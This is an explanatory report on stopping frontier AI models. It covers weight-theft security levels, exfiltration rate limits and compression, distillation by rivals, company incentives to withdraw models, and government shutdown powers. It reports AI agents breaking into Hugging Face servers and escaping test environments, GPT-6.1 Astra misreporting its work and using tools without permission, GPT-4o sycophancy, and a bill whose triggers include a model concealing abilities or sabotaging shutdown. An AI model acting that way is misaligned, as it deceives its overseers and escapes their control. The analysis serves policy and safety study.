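RAND identified 38 ways to try to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

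| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who try everyone at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every sensitive action, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
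| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data leaves, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

A thief can go for the least protected copy of the weights, so a developer has to meet a given security level everywhere it keeps them. RAND therefore recommended keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. Some of its experts wanted to go as low as a few dozen, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. Selling a model through several cloud companies is good for business but works against this advice.

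In 2024, RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out detailed requirements, but a developer would still have to build data centers that meet them.

Anthropic admits that it cannot stop everyone. In its February 2026 risk report, it said it had designed the protections for its stronger models to stop most attackers who do not work for a state. It excluded state programs that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Read literally, this definition might even cover some employees of cloud companies. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders too, so Anthropic seems to claim a little less than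 SL3.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, says Anthropic had not changed these limits by August. It also says no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with newly discovered attack methods. If that is right, OpenAI and Google could not stop them either.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that both of those companies have published safety policies, and such policies cover information security. But a policy describes a company's plans and does not prove that it has reached a given security level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers do not state their levels publicly. He or she guessed that most were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly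 SL3. These estimates agree fairly well with each other and with Anthropic's account of its own security.

In early April Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to improve security, partly because Mythos was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers", according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and in November it delayed training its next model partly to improve security. These steps should make theft harder, especially for criminals. But in August Anthropic still did not claim it could keep out a determined state, although it believed it had a model such a state would want.

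### Weights taken and access gained

There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. In the known cases, people used a model without permission but did not take its weights.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out and said that they had not accessed any weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters spent about three weeks using a key stolen from one victim to attack other organizations. In both cases the off switch worked once someone noticed the problem. If the contractors had taken the weights instead, revoking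 the key would not have stopped them from running the models.

The break-ins that AI agents carried out during tests in 2026 belong in the same category. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), but they were looking for answers to a test. In Hiscott and Hendrycks' account of that summer's incidents, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), "escape" means that agents got out of their test environments without taking the models' weights. A model that copied its own weights to outside machines would create the same problem as a thief.

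The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND also found that most such attackers stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. A state that stole a model in 2025 might well have kept the theft secret until now.

### Slowing the file down

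A frontier model is a very large file, which gives defenders an advantage they lack when protecting a password. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however clever the attack. A developer can therefore slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves.

One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. If security staff took a week to notice the transfer, they would be too late to stop the faster one, but they could cut off the slower one after the thief had received about 8% of the file.

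The SL5 standard calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if the attackers go undetected. The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, which may not be true of a popular service. If the developer in the earlier example runs 10,000 copies, and each writes 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the replies alone would need 320 megabits a second. If they all passed through one connection with a limit that high, a thief who could use its full capacity could take 1 terabyte in about seven hours.

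Compression can help defenders because text compresses far more easily than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests that the strongest models could answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the customer. Very little data would then have to leave the most protected machines.

But thieves can use compression too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary research suggesting that weights could probably be compressed to about one bit per parameter if the thief can repair the damage with further training. A trillion-parameter model would then take up 125 gigabytes instead of 1 terabyte, and copying it out at 1 megabit a second would take just under 12 days. A competent security team would still have time to notice, but with a much smaller margin.

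RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work. Anthropic already uses them, and in February it claimed only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect. It has since set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Neither measure helps if someone carries a disk out of the building or finds a copy at a less protected site.

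### How the risk adds up

Nobody knows how likely a theft is, but even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of having a frontier model's weights stolen. Over three years, its chance of suffering at least one theft is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If five developers each face this risk independently, the chance that at least one suffers a theft in those three years is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

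This calculation assumes each company's risk is independent of the others', which is doubtful. Frontier developers buy from some of the same cloud companies and chipmakers and use much of the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them. A state that can break into one can probably break into another. If their risks were perfectly linked, the chance of at least one theft would be only 14%, but any theft would include models from all five companies. A theft that became public might also make the next one less likely, because other companies could learn from it.

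The yearly risk may also rise. In its August report, Anthropic expected theft to become harder to prevent as developers add computing sites with uneven security and as AI improves attackers' skills faster than companies' defences.

The 14% figure applies if only one company's model has a dangerous ability. If all five companies have models that can break into well-defended networks, a thief needs only one of them, so the risk is closer to 54%.

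### Copying abilities without taking the weights

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. The new model has different weights, and the developer of the original cannot switch it off. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones, but Anthropic forbids rivals from distilling Claude.

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of doing so since February, mostly through fake accounts and resellers. The table shows the five companies for which Anthropic gave a total number of exchanges (requests to Claude and its replies).

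| Company | Exchanges Anthropic observed | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | Collected Claude's reasoning on programming and long tasks to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | Passed Kimi customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the replies for training |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Extracted the reasoning of Claude Opus models, partly through its own customers' requests |
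| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Cleaned up captured reasoning to train its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations and coding sessions through Claude to make training data |

The other two were SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought records of conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which it says ran a reseller through a shell company. Anthropic competes with all seven, and some of the exchanges it counted may not have been used for training. Still, it describes the campaigns in detail, and OpenAI has made similar complaints since early 2025.

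Closing accounts did not end the campaigns. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

The companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps that lead to an answer, because a model learns more from those than from answers alone. Anthropic's research suggests that such training can also strengthen dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects. The new model gains some of Claude's skill without its safeguards, and people can download it if the company publishes its weights, as Chinese developers often do.

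It is unclear how far these copies fall short of Claude. In its August risk report, Anthropic counted distillation as successful if a rival collected roughly 10,000 transcripts and the rival's model improved on tests of programming, hacking or biology. Even Xiaomi's campaign was 40 times that size. But a student model can improve greatly and still be much weaker than its teacher. The best downloadable models still trail the best closed ones by some months, so distillation has apparently not closed the gap.

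Stronger safeguards and restricted access seem to protect the most dangerous abilities better. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's filters, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic observed no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public.

Withdrawing a model stops further distillation, but rivals keep what they have already collected. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a rival could have gathered almost 9 million from Fable 5 in the three days before its withdrawal in June, if Anthropic's defences had not stopped it. One defence rewrites the comments Claude makes between steps of a task to make them less useful for training. For a few days after the launch, perhaps most of the time before the withdrawal, a bug weakened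 this defence on one of the services offering Fable 5.

Anthropic has since made it harder to extract its models' reasoning, but in August it described its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. In October the security firm Xint reported a flaw in the way OpenAI's systems condense long conversations, which let Xint's researchers move reasoning from one model to another. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that this could make distillation cheaper.

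Better defences against distillation may encourage weight theft. Anthropic warned in August that rivals will have more reason to steal a model's weights as developers close the other routes to its abilities.

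## Whether a company would stop a model that earns money

A developer that holds the only copies of a model still has to be willing to stop it. The company loses money as soon as it does so, while most of the harm this might prevent would fall on other people. Since 2025, AI companies have voluntarily stopped or held back several models, but in nearly every case customers either had an equally good alternative or had not yet received the model.

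### What the company weighs

A company that gets a warning about one of its models rarely knows whether the warning is right. If it stops the model, it loses the model's sales and may break contracts that promise customers a working service. Some customers will move to a rival and stay there. If the warning was false, the company takes these losses without preventing any harm.

A rough example shows how far a company's interest can differ from the public's. In April 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, and it has probably grown since. Suppose a company that size earns half its revenue from its newest model. Switching the model off for two weeks to investigate a warning would cost it about $575 million in sales. Suppose also that if the warning is right and the company does nothing, the model will cause $20 billion of damage.

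A company that cares only about money will stop the model when p × s × D is greater than C, where p is the chance that the warning is right, s is the share of the damage the company expects to pay for, D is the damage, and C is the cost of stopping. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would stop the model at any chance above about 3% ($575 million divided by $20 billion). If it expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, it would wait until the chance was above 29%. When the chance is between those two figures, leaving the model on is cheaper for the company but bad for almost everyone else.

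The cost of stopping depends heavily on what customers can use instead. If they moved 70% of their spending to the company's older models, the loss would fall to about $173 million and the 29% threshold would fall to about 9%. But if 5% of the model's customers left for good, the company would lose another $750 million a year, which is more than the two-week stop would cost.

The example's figures for the damage and the company's share of it are invented, and real companies can't estimate either reliably. The example also leaves out the computing costs a company saves while a model is stopped and the losses its customers suffer. But it gives a reasonable idea of when a company would stop a model: when the evidence is strong, a fallback is ready and few customers will leave.

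### Quick stops that cost little

The table lists the main voluntary cases, roughly in order of what they cost.

| Date | What the company did | When it acted | What customers could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o | Three days after release | The previous version of GPT-4o |
| July 2025 | xAI switched off Grok's text replies on X | About 16 hours after a faulty change | Grok's separate app |
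| August 2025 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back | On the day it launched GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Days or weeks before the planned launch | GPT-6 Astra and other new models |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed training its next model and held back some launches | Before training or release | Every Claude model already on sale |

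The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare harm could have affected many people. Once OpenAI accepted that something was wrong, it had little reason to hesitate to withdraw the update, because it still had the earlier version and subscribers paid the same for either.

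Before OpenAI released the model, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a company that judges its models by users' approval will be slow to notice when a model flatters them.

xAI had no such difficulty with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks where everyone could read them. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model, and it launched the next version, Grok 4, the following evening. Leaving the replies on would probably have cost the company more than switching them off, since X depends on advertisers.

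Both companies reversed a recent change and kept the product running. They would have faced a harder choice if the fault had been in the model for a year and they had no version without it.

### A model that users wanted back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, although businesses could still use it through the API. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying subscribers.

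OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, and it might have resisted the protests longer if it had thought the model was dangerous. But GPT-4o had become known for flattery a few months earlier, and some of the strongest protests came from the people most attached to it. When a model harms people by making them depend on it, a company that stops it should expect the people at risk to demand it back.

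OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. By then several families had sued the company, the first more than five months earlier, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a relative's delusions or suicidal thoughts while running on GPT-4o. Waiting until few customers will miss a model is sensible for an ordinary product, but it would be a poor way to handle a dangerous model.

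### Models held back before launch

OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. OpenAI cancelled the model just before its annual developer conference, where it has often introduced new products.

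The model had become less consistently honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the cancellation the same day. That day the company also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

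These faults would also have made GPT-6.1 Astra a bad product. A business that uses an agent to do its accounts does not want one that lies about its work or logs in to systems it was told to leave alone. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI was also able to wait, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. So the case is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over safety, but much weaker evidence of what it would do about a model that was excellent for paying customers and dangerous to outsiders.

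OpenAI also did not say that it had stopped using the model internally. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants development to be safe internally too, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. Her comment suggests that the bar for internal use is lower.

Anthropic announced several kinds of restraint on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give staff time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how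 reliably it follows its users' intentions and acts on good values.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing. The pause on releases may well be the most expensive of these measures, because a finished model earns nothing from the public until it is released. Anthropic itself decides when the filters are good enough to resume releases.

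Rojas (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay "does not change availability of Anthropic's current lineup", so a customer using Claude on November 29 would have noticed no difference the next day.

### How much a six-week delay delays

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that the nonprofit AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates a median resulting delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

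Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic's researchers can keep working while the pretraining run is delayed. They can test ideas on small models, improve the later stages of training and get more out of the models they already have, so they may start the run in January with better methods than they had in November. Anthropic could still lose sales if a rival releases a stronger model during the six-week delay.

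Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses new models in capabilities research. He estimates that if the company kept to the rule while AI was taking over AI development, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all office work about four weeks later. These forecasts model events that have never happened, so the comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than the estimated delays.

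Outsiders can't easily check that the delay is real. One reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the company were misrepresenting a routine step as a pause, someone inside would probably reveal it. That is plausible, particularly since Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators with what it calls "employee-like access". It is also now a public company, and investors could sue if it misled them.

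### Why companies say they will not stop alone

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a safety policy under which it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The new policy still allows a delay if Anthropic leads the field and sees a serious risk of catastrophe.

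Anthropic repeated the argument in June, according to Quartz (2026). It said a real slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. The company wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that any developer that continued in secret could take the lead.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. Promises alone don't solve the problem, since each side gains by breaking them. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief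 scientist signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Fortune (2026). The two companies probably would not have supported this request if they trusted each other to slow down without government help.

A company might also keep going because it fears that a rival would be less careful. Another reader of the LessWrong post illustrated this with numbers. Suppose a company believes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it leads the field, but only 60% if the rival does. Stopping alone would then double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, so even someone who cared nothing for money could reasonably carry on.

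The argument's weakness is that every company can make it, since each can believe it is the careful one and has a financial reason to. Lifland also disputes that pausing achieves nothing. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

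This argument is about building new models, and it gives a company hardly any reason to keep serving a model that has turned out to be dangerous. If Anthropic had chosen to replace Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 for two weeks, its researchers could have gone on working and its rivals would have learned nothing new. Those rivals might have won some of its customers, but a company that kept the model running for that reason would be protecting its sales, not its ability to make AI safer.

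### Who prevails inside the company

A company's leaders may also disagree about whether to stop. OpenAI's unusual structure was supposed to settle such disputes in favour of safety. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and its directors had a duty to humanity, not to investors. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman lasted less than five days. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. The sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

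This dispute was about a chief executive, not about shutting down a model. The directors also explained themselves badly, and employees might have supported them if they had given evidence of a specific danger. But the board had undisputed legal authority to make its decision and still could not enforce it against opposition from the staff and the main investor. A board that wanted to withdraw a profitable model would need both groups to accept the decision, or at least not to revolt.

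Some employees would now push for a company to stop such a model, as the open letter shows. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Such departures can hurt Anthropic and its rivals because they compete for a small number of skilled people. The departures would have more influence on a decision if staff knew about the danger in time. Most of those involved at OpenAI in June and July did not know in time.

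### When restraint pays

A company may also have selfish reasons to stop a profitable model. Amodei argues that good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar influence. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom.

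Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The rise in its shares does not prove that investors like caution, because rumours had spread over the weekend before the announcement that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have been betting on that. Anthropic had also kept all its existing products on sale.

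Investors have a stronger reason to want a company to stop when a disaster is likely. If an accident took 5% off the value of the shares sold in Anthropic's offering, the buyers would lose about $4 billion, seven times the sales lost in the two-week stop described earlier. Stopping early may be more profitable than continuing if the public would notice the accident and trace it to the company.

The threat of lawsuits should have a similar effect. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but says that it "cannot do the job on its own" because the incentives do not line up. There is good reason to think so, since victims of a hack may never learn which model the hacker used, and courts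 take years. The damage from a large enough catastrophe would also exceed everything the company owned, so liability would give it no added reason to prevent even worse ones.

Criticism has not yet forced a company to withdraw anything either. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited its February decision to drop the pause commitment, according to The Next Web. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, Nolan reports. The company announced its delay less than two weeks later. The criticism may have encouraged the announcement, but Amodei's account suggests that Anthropic had already decided on the delay by the time pretraining was due to begin in November.

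Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" to serve its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it does not. According to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to compete over which takes safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave for a more capable model. This description fits both companies' record in 2026 fairly well. These pressures give them a reason to delay a launch by weeks, but much less reason to delay it by a year.

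### Withdrawing a model people depend on

A company's willingness to hold back a new model or pause training is weak evidence that it would withdraw a model people already depend on. Holding back a model loses the company sales it hoped to make, and pausing training loses it time. Withdrawing a model already in use loses it current income, disrupts its customers' work, and usually means admitting that it sold something unsafe.

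The models that companies have chosen to withdraw permanently were either very new or already largely replaced. Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica had barely launched. GPT-4o had been available for almost two years when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, but by then OpenAI had better models and nearly everyone had moved to them.

Google came closer in February 2024, when it switched off its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people. Gemini had produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google did not begin restoring this popular feature until late August, about six months later, and had no equivalent to offer in Gemini in the meantime. But the rest of Gemini kept working, and probably few businesses relied on it for pictures of people.

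No company seems to have voluntarily withdrawn a leading model for more than a few days while many customers depended on it and no good replacement was ready. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and did so in June only under a government order. Many security experts shared its doubts about the evidence, so it was not necessarily putting sales before safety. But early evidence of a new danger will often be weak, and a company with tens of millions of dollars a day at stake will find it easy to conclude that the evidence is too weak to act on.

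## Who can order a shutdown, and what happens if the company refuses

When Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government had no law written for shutting down an AI model. It used export controls instead, which exist to keep foreigners from getting sensitive goods and know-how. Anthropic obeyed the same day, so nobody learned whether a court would have upheld the order or how officials would have enforced it if the company had refused.

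### The letter that stopped Fable 5

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment, and BIS normally keeps it secret. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered foreign nationals everywhere, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

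Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. Commerce cited a regulation on exports that serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation is an odd basis for denying access to a Canadian lawyer or a Japanese programmer. Commerce did not specify which military-intelligence uses it meant.

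Lawyers have a more basic doubt about whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. A customer of Fable 5 never sees the weights or the code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

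Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to a slow release, because foreigners can distill the model from its answers. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original program from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from this kind of export. Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument, that some answers, such as help with building a cyberweapon, could themselves be controlled technology. That would justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

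On balance, the doubters seem to be right about ordinary customers. Commerce has a stronger case when it comes to staff who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology.

Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. The controls ended a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, suggests that other companies may also get faster results that way. A legally doubtful order can therefore be effective if the company prefers to negotiate.

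Even a valid export letter is a poor way to shut down a model, because it controls who may receive a technology and leaves the owner free to keep using it. American customers lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data, so a second letter might cut off only foreign users. An export letter could not have stopped American employees of OpenAI from running the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. It would also do nothing about a copy already abroad.

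The letter makes informal requests harder to refuse. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. Later that month the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organizations first. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such arrangements are when a company that refuses may receive an export letter.

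### What Europe and California can order

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing further supply, and its definition of recall includes disabling a system that customers already have.

The procedure is designed for a dispute that lasts months. The Commission can demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model, through an API or the source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk. Before requiring any measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any commitments the company offers binding. If the company ignores a required measure, the Commission can fine it.

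These enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used them to withdraw a frontier model yet. An order would cover only the EU market, so a developer could block EU customers and keep offering the model elsewhere.

California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general sue a large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework, but it does not let any official order a model shut down. The state would have to ask a court, as the attorney general did when he sued OpenAI in November.

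An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", including of any training under way. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls it the most direct attempt to legislate for a kill switch. The definition covered only copies the developer controlled, which left out stolen weights and copies on customers' machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He issued an order on AI on September 18, 2026, but a governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so California would normally need a new statute before it could switch off a private company's model.

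The British government has refused to create its own shutdown power. A British order would anyway have limited reach over models that run mostly on American machines.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most developed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. It would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

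- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing.
- It offers that system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules and could change these definitions every year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The company would have 15 days to report an incident. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

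The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended behaviour by the model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
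- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from the systems meant to monitor or stop it
- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

These triggers range from very high to surprisingly low. One is ten deaths, while another is a loss of control, which could include a coding agent changing a safety setting without permission. The Secretary would have wide discretion in cases between these extremes, although any order must be proportionate to the incident.

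An order requires the company to act "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. The company must preserve the weights and records, tell users and confirm that it has complied. CISA would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. This check is useful because Anthropic announced its June suspension more than an hour too early.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. If the Secretary did not reply, the request would fail. The request would not suspend the order, so a company could lose a week of sales before anyone reviewed the decision. The company could also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill does not say when an order expires.

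*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the events of June and July. On a plain reading, the bill might not have covered either event. The June jailbreak had caused no known deaths or large losses, and nobody had reported that Fable 5 was acting on its own. The July intrusion might fall under the exemption for structured testing, a problem raised in a CyberScoop commentary. The government could reply that the attack on Hugging Face took place outside the test environment, but OpenAI had never offered the prototype to anyone else, which would be another obstacle.

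The bill also conflicts with the national-security memo that Krikorian quotes, under which no company should be able to disable AI that American forces depend on. A developer that must be able to shut down every copy needs a remote switch on the military's machines. To avoid the conflict, the bill needs an exception for those machines, which the current text lacks.

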